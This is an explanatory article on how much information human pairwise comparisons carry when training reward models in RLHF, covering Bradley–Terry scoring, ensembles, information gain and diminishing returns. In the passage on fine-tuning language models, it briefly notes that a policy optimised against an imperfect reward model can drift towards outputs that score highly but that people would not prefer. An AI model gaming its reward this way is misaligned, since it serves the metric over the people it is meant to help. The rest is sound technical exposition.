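# How much information human comparisons carry as a reward model learns

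## What is a preference query, and how does a reward model learn from it?

A preference query is a request to say which of two outputs is better, together with the answer. The outputs may be two chatbot replies, two summaries of an article or two short films of a robot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, usually uses such comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the approach to problems with these hard-to-specify goals. Few people could define a helpful reply precisely enough for a computer to optimise it, but most can pick the better of two replies. Lambert also points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

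### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the loop in a form that later work has largely kept. They trained simulated robots to move and software agents to play Atari games. The policy, the system being trained, acts for a while, and the program records what it does. The program then shows a person pairs of clips from that record, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, marks the two as equal or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that fits all the answers so far. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise this predicted reward, and the policy's new behaviour supplies new clips.

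The reward model saves human time, since a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, more than people can grade. In these experiments, people took three to five seconds per comparison and judged less than 1% of what the agents did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 answers brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward, though each result with human answers comes from a single run. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from another 900 answers, given in under an hour, although the researchers had no reward function for that task.

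For language models, the loop starts with an extra stage, fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard sequence. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people, fit a reward model to comparisons between the model's outputs, and then train the model against that reward. In the last step, training adjusts the policy to maximise the predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model it started as. Because the reward model is only an estimate, training without the penalty can push the policy towards outputs that score highly but that people would not prefer.

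Annotators often report both which answer they prefer and how strongly. Some interfaces offer a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and others offer an eight-step scale with no tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer won. The winning answer may still be a poor one, because it was only judged better than one alternative.

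### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from a choice, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to answers. Almost all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on nothing but the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of output A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the output with the higher reward is 73% when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3. Chess players use the same idea when they estimate the chance of winning from the difference between two Elo ratings.

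Training then adjusts the reward model so that the answers people actually gave become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With natural logarithms, this gives the following values.

| Reward difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scored output | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
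|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The same formula gives the strength of an answer's pull on the score difference, which is one minus the probability the model had given to that answer. When the scores are tied, the pull is 0.5. When they differ by 3, the pull is only 0.05 if the answer agrees with the model's ranking, but 0.95 if it contradicts it.

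*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of reward, and a score has no meaning on its own. Researchers therefore test a reward model on comparisons held out of training. They count how often it ranks the pair correctly and check its calibration. Among pairs where it predicts a 73% preference for one response, people should prefer that response about 73% of the time.

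The reward model for a chatbot is usually itself a language model. Developers add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into a single number, then train the model on the comparisons. Lambert reports that developers most commonly go through the data only once, since repeated passes lead to overfitting.

The formula is a convenient simplification that people don't follow exactly. It implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in quality grows, but a tired annotator may press the wrong button even on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, a reward difference of 3 predicts a 91% preference for the higher-reward option instead of 95%, and no difference, however large, predicts more than 95%.

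Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Liu and colleagues explain that DPO replaces the reward difference in that loss with how much training has raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, multiplied by a constant.

### Model uncertainty and human noise

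A reward model may predict 50% for either of two reasons, and what to ask next depends heavily on which one applies. A robotics experiment illustrates the difference. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), users taught a robot arm a variant of mini-golf by comparing pairs of shots. The game has eight targets, and their worth depends on the user's taste.

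Suppose the user has compared shots at seven of the targets many times but has never judged a shot at the eighth. Any prediction about the eighth is a guess, though a handful of answers would settle it. Doubt about the reward function that more answers can remove is called model uncertainty. Now suppose the user likes two targets almost equally and sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. After a thousand comparisons, the reward model will have learned that the choice is close to a toss-up, but the next answer will be as hard to predict as ever. Variation in answers that remains even when the reward function is known is called human noise.

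Technical papers call model uncertainty "epistemic" and human noise "aleatoric". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of the aleatoric kind, since no amount of data improves on a forecast of 50% heads. A learner that always queries the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict may use all its queries on pairs that are unpredictable only because human answers to them are noisy.

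*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tried to produce each kind of doubt separately. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected outputs in some training comparisons to imitate human noise, and gave the reward model outputs unlike those in its training data to create model uncertainty. Their model, which attaches an uncertainty to its scores, detected the noise from the swapped labels and was less certain on unfamiliar outputs than on familiar ones. The test may be too clean, because real annotators do not disagree by flipping labels at random.

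The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes disagreement among annotators to factors such as their instructions, cultural context, time pressure and ambiguity in the question. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined datasets in which several people rated the same input, and found that the ratings often form polarised groups. Some annotators are also more careful than others, so one common refinement, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the reward difference by a reliability number for each person. At a reward difference of 1, an annotator with reliability 3 picks the better output 95% of the time, while one with reliability 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time.

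The boundary between the two kinds of doubt is therefore less firm than in the coin example. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, a reward model that gives each answer one score for everybody can only predict a 50% chance that the longer answer is preferred, however many comparisons it is trained on. A model that also accounts for who is choosing could learn the pattern. What counts as human noise thus depends on the kind of reward model, which most often assumes a single reward function for everyone.

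### Ensembles

A single reward model gives one probability per pair, so a prediction of 50% does not show which kind of doubt caused it. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble, either several reward models or one model with several output layers, and use the disagreement among its members to estimate model uncertainty. Every member of a well-trained ensemble should predict about 50% on the two mini-golf targets the user likes equally. On the target the user has never judged, one member may predict 90% and another 15%.

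Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. Training several full copies of a large language model takes a lot of compute. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of such methods, describes designs that need less, in which the reward models share one pretrained model and differ only in a small output layer or a small add-on called an adapter. The spread of the reward models' scores, typically their standard deviation, serves as the estimate of uncertainty.

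Even ensemble members trained on identical data can score the same output differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers put ten output layers on one small language model, Gemma-2B-IT, and trained them all on the same comparisons. On each of four test sets, the variance of the scores averaged more than 4, a typical spread of about two reward points. A two-point change in one output's score would be enough to turn a predicted 73% preference for it into a 73% preference for the other. Some of that spread may be harmless, because only the differences between outputs' scores count. If one output layer scores every output two points higher than another layer does, the two still agree on every comparison. Disagreement about which output wins is therefore the safer measure, and Christiano and colleagues used it.

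An ensemble can also understate uncertainty, because members built on the same pretrained model may agree on a wrong answer. Human noise can be tested more directly by asking several people the same question. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the two approaches, measuring model uncertainty by disagreement within an ensemble and human noise by disagreement among repeated annotations. However, each repeat uses up an answer that could have gone to a new pair.

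### Choosing the pairs and answering them

A policy can produce far more pairs than people can judge, so someone has to decide which ones to show. The set of possible queries is called the candidate pool. Random selection draws from the pool regardless of what the reward model can already predict. Active selection scores each candidate with a formula, called the selection rule, and sends the highest-scoring ones to the annotator. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show and kept those on which their three reward models disagreed most. Other rules estimate the information gain, which is how much one answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function.

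Many experiments replace the annotator with a program, because a fair test of selection rules needs thousands of answers over many repeated runs. The program may use the true reward in a game, or it may be a larger reward model or a language model with instructions on how to judge. This substitution can affect the results. Christiano and colleagues tried both human and simulated annotators and found that on the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better. On most of the Atari games, a set of human answers often performed about as well as a simulated set 40% smaller. A program that always picks the output with the higher reward also removes the noise in human answers, which is one of the main hazards for a method that selects uncertain pairs.

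The source of the outputs in the pool also matters. On-policy queries compare outputs of the current policy, so Christiano and colleagues took their candidates from the agent's latest behaviour. Lambert uses the term more loosely for language models, applying it to comparisons between outputs from the current family of models, which may be a version or two behind. Bıyık and colleagues instead chose their queries from a pool that did not depend on a policy in training.

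In all these arrangements, a comparison has two possible answers, so it provides "at most 1 bit of information", as Bıyık and colleagues put it. An answer that the reward model could already predict provides less, but the annotator's time costs the same. If the model soon predicts most answers, later comparisons will tend to provide less information for the same money.

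## How much information can one comparison carry?

The information an answer carries is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy.

### Entropy

Entropy starts from the surprise of a single event. If a model gives an event the probability p, the surprise when it happens is −log2 p, in bits. An event with a probability of 50% has a surprise of 1 bit. At 90% the surprise is only 0.152 bits, and at 10% it is 3.322 bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all the possible outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. If the model expects output A to win a comparison with probability p, the entropy of the answer is

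h(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

For a 90% prediction, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. Entropy peaks at 1 bit when the model predicts 50%, falls to 0.84 bits at 73% and 0.29 bits at 95%, and reaches zero when the answer is certain.

A reward model's training loss measures the same surprise in nats instead of bits, because it uses natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the loss of 0.69 on a pair with tied scores equals 1 bit.

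### Information gain

Entropy can also measure the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. The learner gives each candidate reward function a probability and updates these probabilities after each answer. The information gain of a query is the entropy of these probabilities before the answer minus the entropy the learner expects afterwards.

Suppose a household robot's user wants it to carry plates either quickly or slowly, and the robot gives each possibility a probability of 50%, so its uncertainty about the reward function is 1 bit. The robot shows one fast clip and one slow clip, and 90% of the time the user picks the one that fits their taste. After either choice, the robot gives the matching reward function a probability of 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The information gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

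With a realistic reward model, this calculation is much harder, because there are endlessly many candidate reward functions and the learner would have to work out a new set of probabilities for every possible answer to every query. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by rewriting the information gain in terms of the answer. The step rests on Bayes' rule. For any reward function r and answer y,

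P(r | y) / P(r) = P(y | r) / P(y)

The left side is the factor by which the answer raises or lowers the probability of r. The right side compares how strongly r predicted the answer with how strongly the learner predicted it overall. Taking the logarithm of both sides and averaging over all reward functions and answers turns the left side into the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the answer, so

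information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | r)

Here H(answer) is the learner's current uncertainty about the answer. H(answer | r) is the uncertainty that would remain if r were known to be the true reward function, and it is averaged over the candidate reward functions. This remaining uncertainty comes from noise in the human's answers. In the plate example, the robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the user's noise accounts for 0.469 bits of that, so the result is again 0.531 bits.

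Both entropies now concern a question with two answers, so they are easy to compute. The learner can also score every candidate query with its current probabilities, instead of working out 2,000 hypothetical updates for 1,000 queries. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) traces the underlying measure to Lindley (1956) and MacKay (1992). Houlsby and colleagues named their version BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is still used in robotics, where *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) selects pairs of robot movements by their information gain.

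### The one-bit limit

The two-term form shows why a comparison carries at most one bit on average. The entropy of a two-way answer is at most 1 bit, and human noise can only reduce the gain. The same reasoning applies to choices among more than two options. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that a choice among N options carries at most log2 N bits, which is 3 bits for eight options.

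A comparison carries a full bit only if the learner assigns both answers equal probability and every candidate reward function determines the answer with certainty. Human error quickly reduces this amount. The following figures assume two equally likely reward functions that favour opposite outputs, as in the plate example.

| How often the person picks the output their reward function favours | Information gain |
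|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

An answer from a person who is right 75% of the time carries about a third as much information as one from a person who is right 90% of the time.

The limit applies to the average over possible answers, and a single answer can exceed it. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) defines the gain from a particular answer first and then averages. Suppose there are 16 equally likely reward functions, of which one predicts A with certainty and the other 15 predict B. If the person picks A, one reward function remains and the uncertainty falls by 4 bits. But this happens one time in 16, and the answer B reduces the uncertainty by only 0.09 bits, so the average reduction is 0.34 bits.

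An answer can also increase uncertainty. Suppose the robot gives the "fast" reward function a probability of 90%, and the user, who is right 90% of the time, picks the slow clip. The new evidence exactly cancels the old, and the uncertainty rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. By the robot's estimate, this answer has an 18% chance of occurring. Averaged over both answers, the query has an information gain of 0.21 bits, and this average can never be negative.

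### Two queries that look like coin flips

A prediction of 50% can reflect model uncertainty or human noise, and information gain distinguishes the two. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two queries. In the first, the person is indifferent between the options whatever their reward function. In the second, half the candidate reward functions make one option almost certain to win, and the other half do the same for the other option. The figures below take "almost certain" to mean 99%.

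| | Indifferent person | Confident person of unknown taste |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A under half the reward functions | 50% | 99% |
| Chance of choosing A under the other half | 50% | 1% |
| Learner's overall prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty if the reward function were known | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

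The confident person's answer eliminates nearly half of the candidate reward functions, while the indifferent person's answer fits all of them equally well. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which a learner that ranked queries only by its uncertainty about the answer kept asking about points where the answers were especially noisy.

Bıyık and colleagues also give the example of a robot whose user prefers a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, a reliable answer would cut the range of possible speeds in half, but no user can see the difference. A choice between 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point, and most users could answer it. Choosing questions by information gain therefore tends to select ones that people find easy, although the formula has no separate term for ease.

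An ensemble of reward models gives an estimate of the same quantity. The two ensemble members that predicted 90% and 15% for the unjudged mini-golf target have an average prediction of 52.5%, which has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The entropies of their separate predictions average 0.539 bits, so the estimated information gain is 0.46 bits. If both members had predicted 52.5%, the estimate would be zero.

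Such estimates depend on the learner's assumptions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of their method's model of human choice limits the method. If that model treats people's answers as more reliable than they are, it will overestimate how much information the answers carry. An ensemble whose members share a mistake will underestimate that information.

### An approximation for small uncertainty

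When the learner's uncertainty is small, a simpler formula shows which pairs are informative. Let d be the learner's average estimate of the reward difference r(A) − r(B), V the variance of that difference across the candidate reward functions, and p = σ(d) the predicted chance that A wins under the Bradley–Terry model.

The logistic curve has a slope of p(1 − p) at d. A candidate reward function that puts the difference at d + e, where e is small, therefore predicts that A is preferred with a probability of about p + p(1 − p)e. Across the candidates, the variance of these predictions is about p²(1 − p)²V.

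The remaining step uses the shape of the entropy curve. Because the curve bends downwards, the entropy of an average prediction is higher than the average entropy of the separate predictions. That gap is the information gain. When the predictions lie close together, the gap is half their variance times the sharpness of the bend, which in nats is 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying these together gives

information gain ≈ ½ p(1 − p) V nats

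*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result in which a weight β controls how strongly the reward difference affects the choice. The information is then ½ p(1 − p) β² V, with an error that shrinks as the cube of β. Careful annotators are valuable because β is squared. On a toss-up pair, halving an annotator's β cuts the information in their answer to about a quarter.

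The approximation is good when V is small. If the reward difference is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, the formula gives 0.045 bits and the exact value is 0.044. For +1 or −1, it gives 0.18 bits and the exact value is 0.16. For +3 or −3, it gives 1.62 bits, more than the 1 bit that a two-way answer can carry. The exact value is 0.72.

A comparison with a predictable outcome carries little information because the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The table below keeps the learner's uncertainty about the reward difference fixed, at a standard deviation of 0.5, and varies only the average difference.

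| Average reward difference | Predicted preference for the better output | Approximate information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.045 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 0.035 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 0.008 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.001 bits |

At a difference of 5, the exact difference is just as uncertain as it is at 0, but the answer barely depends on its exact value. An unexpected answer would change the reward model a good deal, but it is too rare to raise the average information much.

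Near-identical outputs carry little information for a different reason, which is that V is small. The variance of a difference depends on how the two rewards move together:

V = Var r(A) + Var r(B) − 2 Cov(r(A), r(B))

When two summaries differ by one comma, the learner may be very uncertain about how good they are, but any reward function that gives one a high score will almost certainly give the other a high score too. If each reward has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.99, V is 0.08, and the information gain is about 0.014 bits when either summary is equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards were uncorrelated, V would be 8, a hundred times as large. If the summaries are identical, V and the information gain are both zero.

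The most informative pairs therefore differ in ways whose value the learner does not yet know, and neither output is obviously better. The person must also notice the difference. *Asking Smarter Questions* models this by giving each feature of a robot's movement its own weight in the person's answer. Its rule for choosing pairs then favours those that differ in the features the person is likely to pay attention to.

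### How the measures relate

Researchers often score comparisons with other quantities, mainly Fisher information and the variance of an ensemble's predictions. The approximation relates these quantities to information gain and shows where they differ from it.

Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the answers change when the reward function's parameters change. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, and let x be the list of differences between the two outputs' features. The Fisher information of a comparison is then the matrix p(1 − p) x xᵀ. Fisher information does not depend on how much the learner already knows, so if the reward function stays the same, the hundredth copy of a comparison has as much of it as the first.

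Fisher information and the learner's current uncertainty together give an estimate of information gain. Kirsch and Gal derive two such estimates by assuming that this uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve. For one comparison on a weighted-sum reward, the estimates reduce to ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)V) and the slightly larger ½ p(1 − p)V, which is the approximation above.

The two estimates diverge when a learner plans several comparisons together. The simpler formula adds the scores of the separate queries and ignores any overlap between them. Suppose a learner plans to ask the same toss-up question ten times, with V = 1. The simpler formula gives 1.8 bits in total, while the logarithmic one gives 0.9 bits because each repeat leaves less to learn. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies Fisher information to the last layer of a language model's reward model. One criterion it describes, D-optimal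 design, picks the comparisons that minimize the volume of the region of plausible weights.

One measure of ensemble disagreement, used in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), multiplies the share of members that score A higher by the share that score B higher. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the members split evenly, regardless of how confident they are. If half the members predict a 51% chance that A is preferred and half predict 49%, the score is 0.25, although the information gain is only 0.0003 bits. If they predict 99% and 1% instead, the score is still 0.25, but the information gain is 0.92 bits.

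The variance of the predicted probabilities does separate those two cases. For small disagreements, the information gain in nats is this variance divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average prediction. Ranking pairs by variance therefore gives nearly the same order as ranking them by information gain when their average predictions are similar. The rankings can differ when one pair is a toss-up and another is not. A spread of two percentage points around a 95% prediction implies about five times as much information as the same spread around 50%, because moving a confident prediction by two points takes a much larger disagreement about rewards.

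### Was the backflip learned from 900 bits?

The best-known figure for the information in human comparisons comes from Christiano and colleagues, who taught a robot to do a backflip by answering about 900 comparisons themselves. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls these answers "around 900 individual bits of feedback". At eight bits per character, 900 bits would store about 112 characters of text. That is less text than the short reward function the researchers wrote by hand as an alternative, which took them two hours and produced a less elegant backflip.

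OpenAI reports that the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background, and it used that experience to learn which movements raised the predicted reward. The 900 answers therefore only had to convey what the researchers wanted, not how the robot should move to achieve it.

The answers conveyed at most 900 bits of information. The information in a series of answers is the sum of what each one adds to those before it, and a two-way answer adds at most one bit on average. Processing the answers cannot increase the total. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that a reward function learned from choices cannot contain more information about the true one than the number of bits needed to represent the choice data.

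The bound assumes that every answer was a choice between two options. The interface also let people mark two clips as equally good, and Christiano and colleagues say that ties can be quite informative if they are not too common. With three usable answers, the limit rises to log2 3, or 1.58 bits per query, for a total of about 1,400 bits.

The true amount was probably still well below 900 bits. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in a way that caps every prediction at 95%, which limits a two-way comparison to 0.71 bits and 900 of them to about 640. The total would reach 640 only if the reward model gave both answers equal odds in every comparison. An answer the model can already predict with 90% confidence carries at most 0.469 bits, even from a person who never makes a mistake. Such answers should become more common as training goes on, and Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020),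 in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, expect information gain to decline as the learner learns more about the reward function.

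## Must later comparisons carry less than earlier ones?

Bıyık and colleagues mention in one sentence that later comparisons carry less information, as a reason to choose queries carefully. Theory supports them to this extent: if the comparisons are chosen at random and the person's reward function stays the same, an answer never carries more information, on average, than the one before it. A learner that chooses its own questions can sometimes avoid the decline, but rarely for long if people answer as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

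### Asking the same question again

The plate-carrying robot started with two equally likely reward functions, "fast" and "slow", and the user's first answer carried 0.531 bits. Suppose later answers have raised the probability of "fast" to 95%. The probability that the user picks the fast clip is now 86% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). The answer's entropy is therefore 0.584 bits, of which the user's noise still accounts for 0.469. The remaining 0.115 bits are the information the answer carries about the reward function, about a fifth of what it carried at the start, even though the user's error rate hasn't changed.

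If the robot starts from scratch and asks this one question four times, the average figures are as follows.

| Question | Average information gain | Average uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 2nd | 0.211 bits | 0.258 bits |
| 3rd | 0.120 bits | 0.138 bits |
| 4th | 0.060 bits | 0.078 bits |

The information an answer carries can differ a lot from the average. The third answer again carries 0.531 bits if the first two cancel out, but only 0.030 bits if they agree.

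### Why the average falls

The information gained from successive answers adds up (the chain rule), and the total cannot exceed the learner's initial uncertainty, because uncertainty cannot fall below zero. A learner that begins with 1,000 equally likely reward functions has about 10 bits of uncertainty, so fewer than 100 of its questions can carry 0.1 bits or more on average, however many it asks.

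This limit does not determine when the decline happens. It also does not apply when the reward function depends on a number that can take any value in a range, because specifying such a number exactly would take infinitely many bits.

A second argument applies in both cases. The formula for information gain subtracts human noise from the learner's uncertainty about the answer. For a given query, the noise term stays the same however many other questions the person has answered, provided that a slip on one question does not make a slip on another more likely. The learner's uncertainty cannot rise on average, because extra data never worsen an ideal learner's predictions on average. A given query therefore carries, on average, at most as much information later as it would have earlier.

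Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove the corresponding result for examples drawn independently from one source. In that case, the next answer carries no more information than the earlier answers did on average.

These diminishing returns also help justify a common shortcut. Finding the best sequence of questions is generally computationally intractable, so most active methods pick the best single question at each step. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues show that this method gains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, asking about 2.3 times as many guarantees at least 90% of the information. They also derive a rule for when to stop asking.

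### A second question worth more than the first

Diminishing returns apply to a fixed query, but a learner that waits for one answer before choosing the next query can gain more from the second query than from the first.

Suppose the robot's user cares about only one aspect of how it carries plates. The unknown a is 1 if that aspect is speed and 2 if it is distance from obstacles. The unknown b is whether the user wants more or less of it. All four combinations are equally likely, so the robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

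The robot can show the user two settings menus, one for speed and one for distance, and ask which is better. The user picks the menu they need with 90% probability. The robot can also ask the user to compare a fast clip with a slow one. If a is 1, the answer reveals b with certainty, and if a is 2, the user picks at random. If the robot instead compares a clip where it stays well clear of obstacles with one where it passes close to them, the answer reveals b with certainty when a is 2, and the user picks at random when a is 1.

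| Query | Information gain at the start | Information gain after the user picks the speed menu |
|---|---|---|
| Speed menu or distance menu | 0.531 bits | 0.211 bits |
| Fast clip or slow clip | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Wide clip or close clip | 0.5 bits | 0.1 bits |

At the start, each comparison of clips carries half a bit because there is a 50% chance that the user answers at random. Once the user has picked the speed menu, the chance of a random answer between the fast and slow clips is 10%, so that comparison carries 0.9 bits.

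The fast-or-slow query still follows the rule for fixed queries. It carries 0.9 bits if the user picks the speed menu and 0.1 bits if they pick the distance menu, which averages to the original 0.5. The robot learns more because it chooses its second question after seeing the first answer. Its two questions yield 1.431 bits, compared with 1.031 for the best pair fixed in advance.

The gain does not last. After both answers, 0.569 bits of uncertainty remain, and no query carries more than 0.211 bits. The example also shows a gap in the guarantee for step-by-step choice, because the proof treats the questions as a set and so does not by itself cover plans in which the next question depends on earlier answers.

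### Halving against random questions

In some settings a learner can avoid the decline altogether. In the earlier example, the user's preferred speed lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. If this user never made a mistake, even between speeds that no one could tell apart, comparing two speeds just either side of 5 would halve the range, and the robot could keep halving what remained in the same way.

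Each answer carries a full bit, the eleventh as much as the first. Ten answers narrow the range to about one centimetre per second, 1/1024 of its original width.

A robot that splits the range at random points does far worse, because most of its questions soon fall outside the part of the range that is still possible, where the answer is already determined. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky) analyses this as the game of high-low, in which a player guesses at a hidden number and learns whether it is higher or lower. A random guess carries 0.72 bits (half a nat) times the share of the range that is still possible. After n random guesses that share averages 2/(n + 2), which gives the following comparison.

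| Question | Halving | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 bit | 0.72 bits |
| 100th | 1 bit | 0.014 bits |
| 1,000th | 1 bit | 0.0014 bits |

Random guessing takes about 2,000 questions to narrow the range as far as ten halving questions do, and the 2,000 answers carry about 10 bits in total.

With more than one unknown, a learner usually cannot find the question that would split the possibilities in half. Seung and his co-authors therefore train a committee of models on the same answers and ask about inputs on which the members disagree, much as an ensemble of reward models does. In their two test problems, the information per question settles at a constant above zero. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) proves that if a two-member committee's information gain stays above some positive level, its prediction error falls exponentially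 with the number of questions.

Such questions become harder to find as learning goes on. The number of answers the committee needs to reach an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε), but the number of candidates it has to examine grows with 1/ε. Halving the error therefore takes a few more answers and about twice as many candidates. The analysis also assumes that the answers contain no noise, which can't be counted on when collecting human preferences.

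### Random comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality. The approximation ½ p(1 − p)V nats shows how quickly the information then falls.

Start with a reward function that has a single unknown weight, and suppose that every comparison has the same Fisher information f about that weight. After n answers, the variance of the learner's estimate is about 1/(nf). If x is the difference between the two outputs' features, the variance V of the reward difference is x²/(nf). Since f equals p(1 − p)x², the information in the next answer is

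½ p(1 − p) · x²/(nf) = 1/(2n) nats

With d weights, let F be the average Fisher information matrix of a random comparison. The learner's uncertainty about the weights is then about F⁻¹/n. Averaging ½ p(1 − p)V over random pairs gives the trace of F⁻¹F, the sum of its diagonal entries, divided by 2n. Because F⁻¹F is the identity matrix, its trace is d, so

information in the next comparison ≈ d/(2n) nats

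For ten weights, the formula gives 0.072 bits at the 100th comparison and 0.0072 bits at the 1,000th.

The rigorous version goes back to Clarke and Barron's *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (1990). They compared the probabilities a Bayesian learner assigns to a series of n observations with the true probabilities, and found that the distance between them grows as (d/2) ln n plus a constant. The next observation therefore adds about d/(2n). Xu and Raginsky use results of this kind to derive the same rate for a learner's next prediction.

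Logarithmic growth means that each doubling of the data adds the same amount, d/2 bits. With ten weights, comparisons 101 to 200 carry 5 bits in total, and so do comparisons 201 to 400. After 1,000 comparisons, the learner needs another 1,000 to gain 5 more bits.

The formula does not depend on how noisy the annotator is. A careless annotator's answers reveal less, but they also leave the learner with more uncertainty to resolve, and the two effects cancel. The annotator's care does affect the total, for which Xu and Raginsky give an expression that includes half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. If a more careful annotator's answers had four times the Fisher information, a learner with ten weights would gain 10 more bits in all. Nearly all of that advantage would come early, since the 1,000th answer would carry about 0.0072 bits with either annotator.

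The law rests on several assumptions:

- The true reward function belongs to the family the learner considers, and it does not change.
- The pairs come independently from one source.
- The weights lie within a bounded range, and the answer probabilities vary smoothly with them.
- There are many more comparisons than weights.

The last assumption may not hold for language models. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the internal state of LLaMA 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. A reward model that learns only one weight per feature would have d = 4,096. At 1,000 comparisons, the formula would give 2.95 bits per answer, but a two-way choice can carry at most 1 bit. The result drops below 1 bit only after about 3,000 comparisons, and at 100,000 it is 0.03 bits. Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, and with billions of weights the formula gives no usable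 figure.

The second assumption is easier to relax. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives a result comparable to Clarke and Barron's for observations that depend on one another and come from a changing source. Comparisons have both properties when a learner chooses them based on earlier answers.

### Why close calls defeat halving

Could the robot avoid this decline by halving the range of speeds, as it did with the infallible user? Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the user's preferred speed. The reward difference between two clips is then proportional to the gap between their speeds times the distance from the midpoint of those speeds to the preferred speed.

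As the robot narrows the range, the preferred speed must lie closer to the midpoint of the next question, so the two clips become almost equally good and the user's answer becomes almost random. An answer carries 0.16 bits when the possible reward differences are ±1, 0.044 bits when they are ±0.5, and 0.011 bits when they are ±0.25. Each time the range halves, the information in an answer falls to about a quarter, so the next halving takes about four times as many questions.

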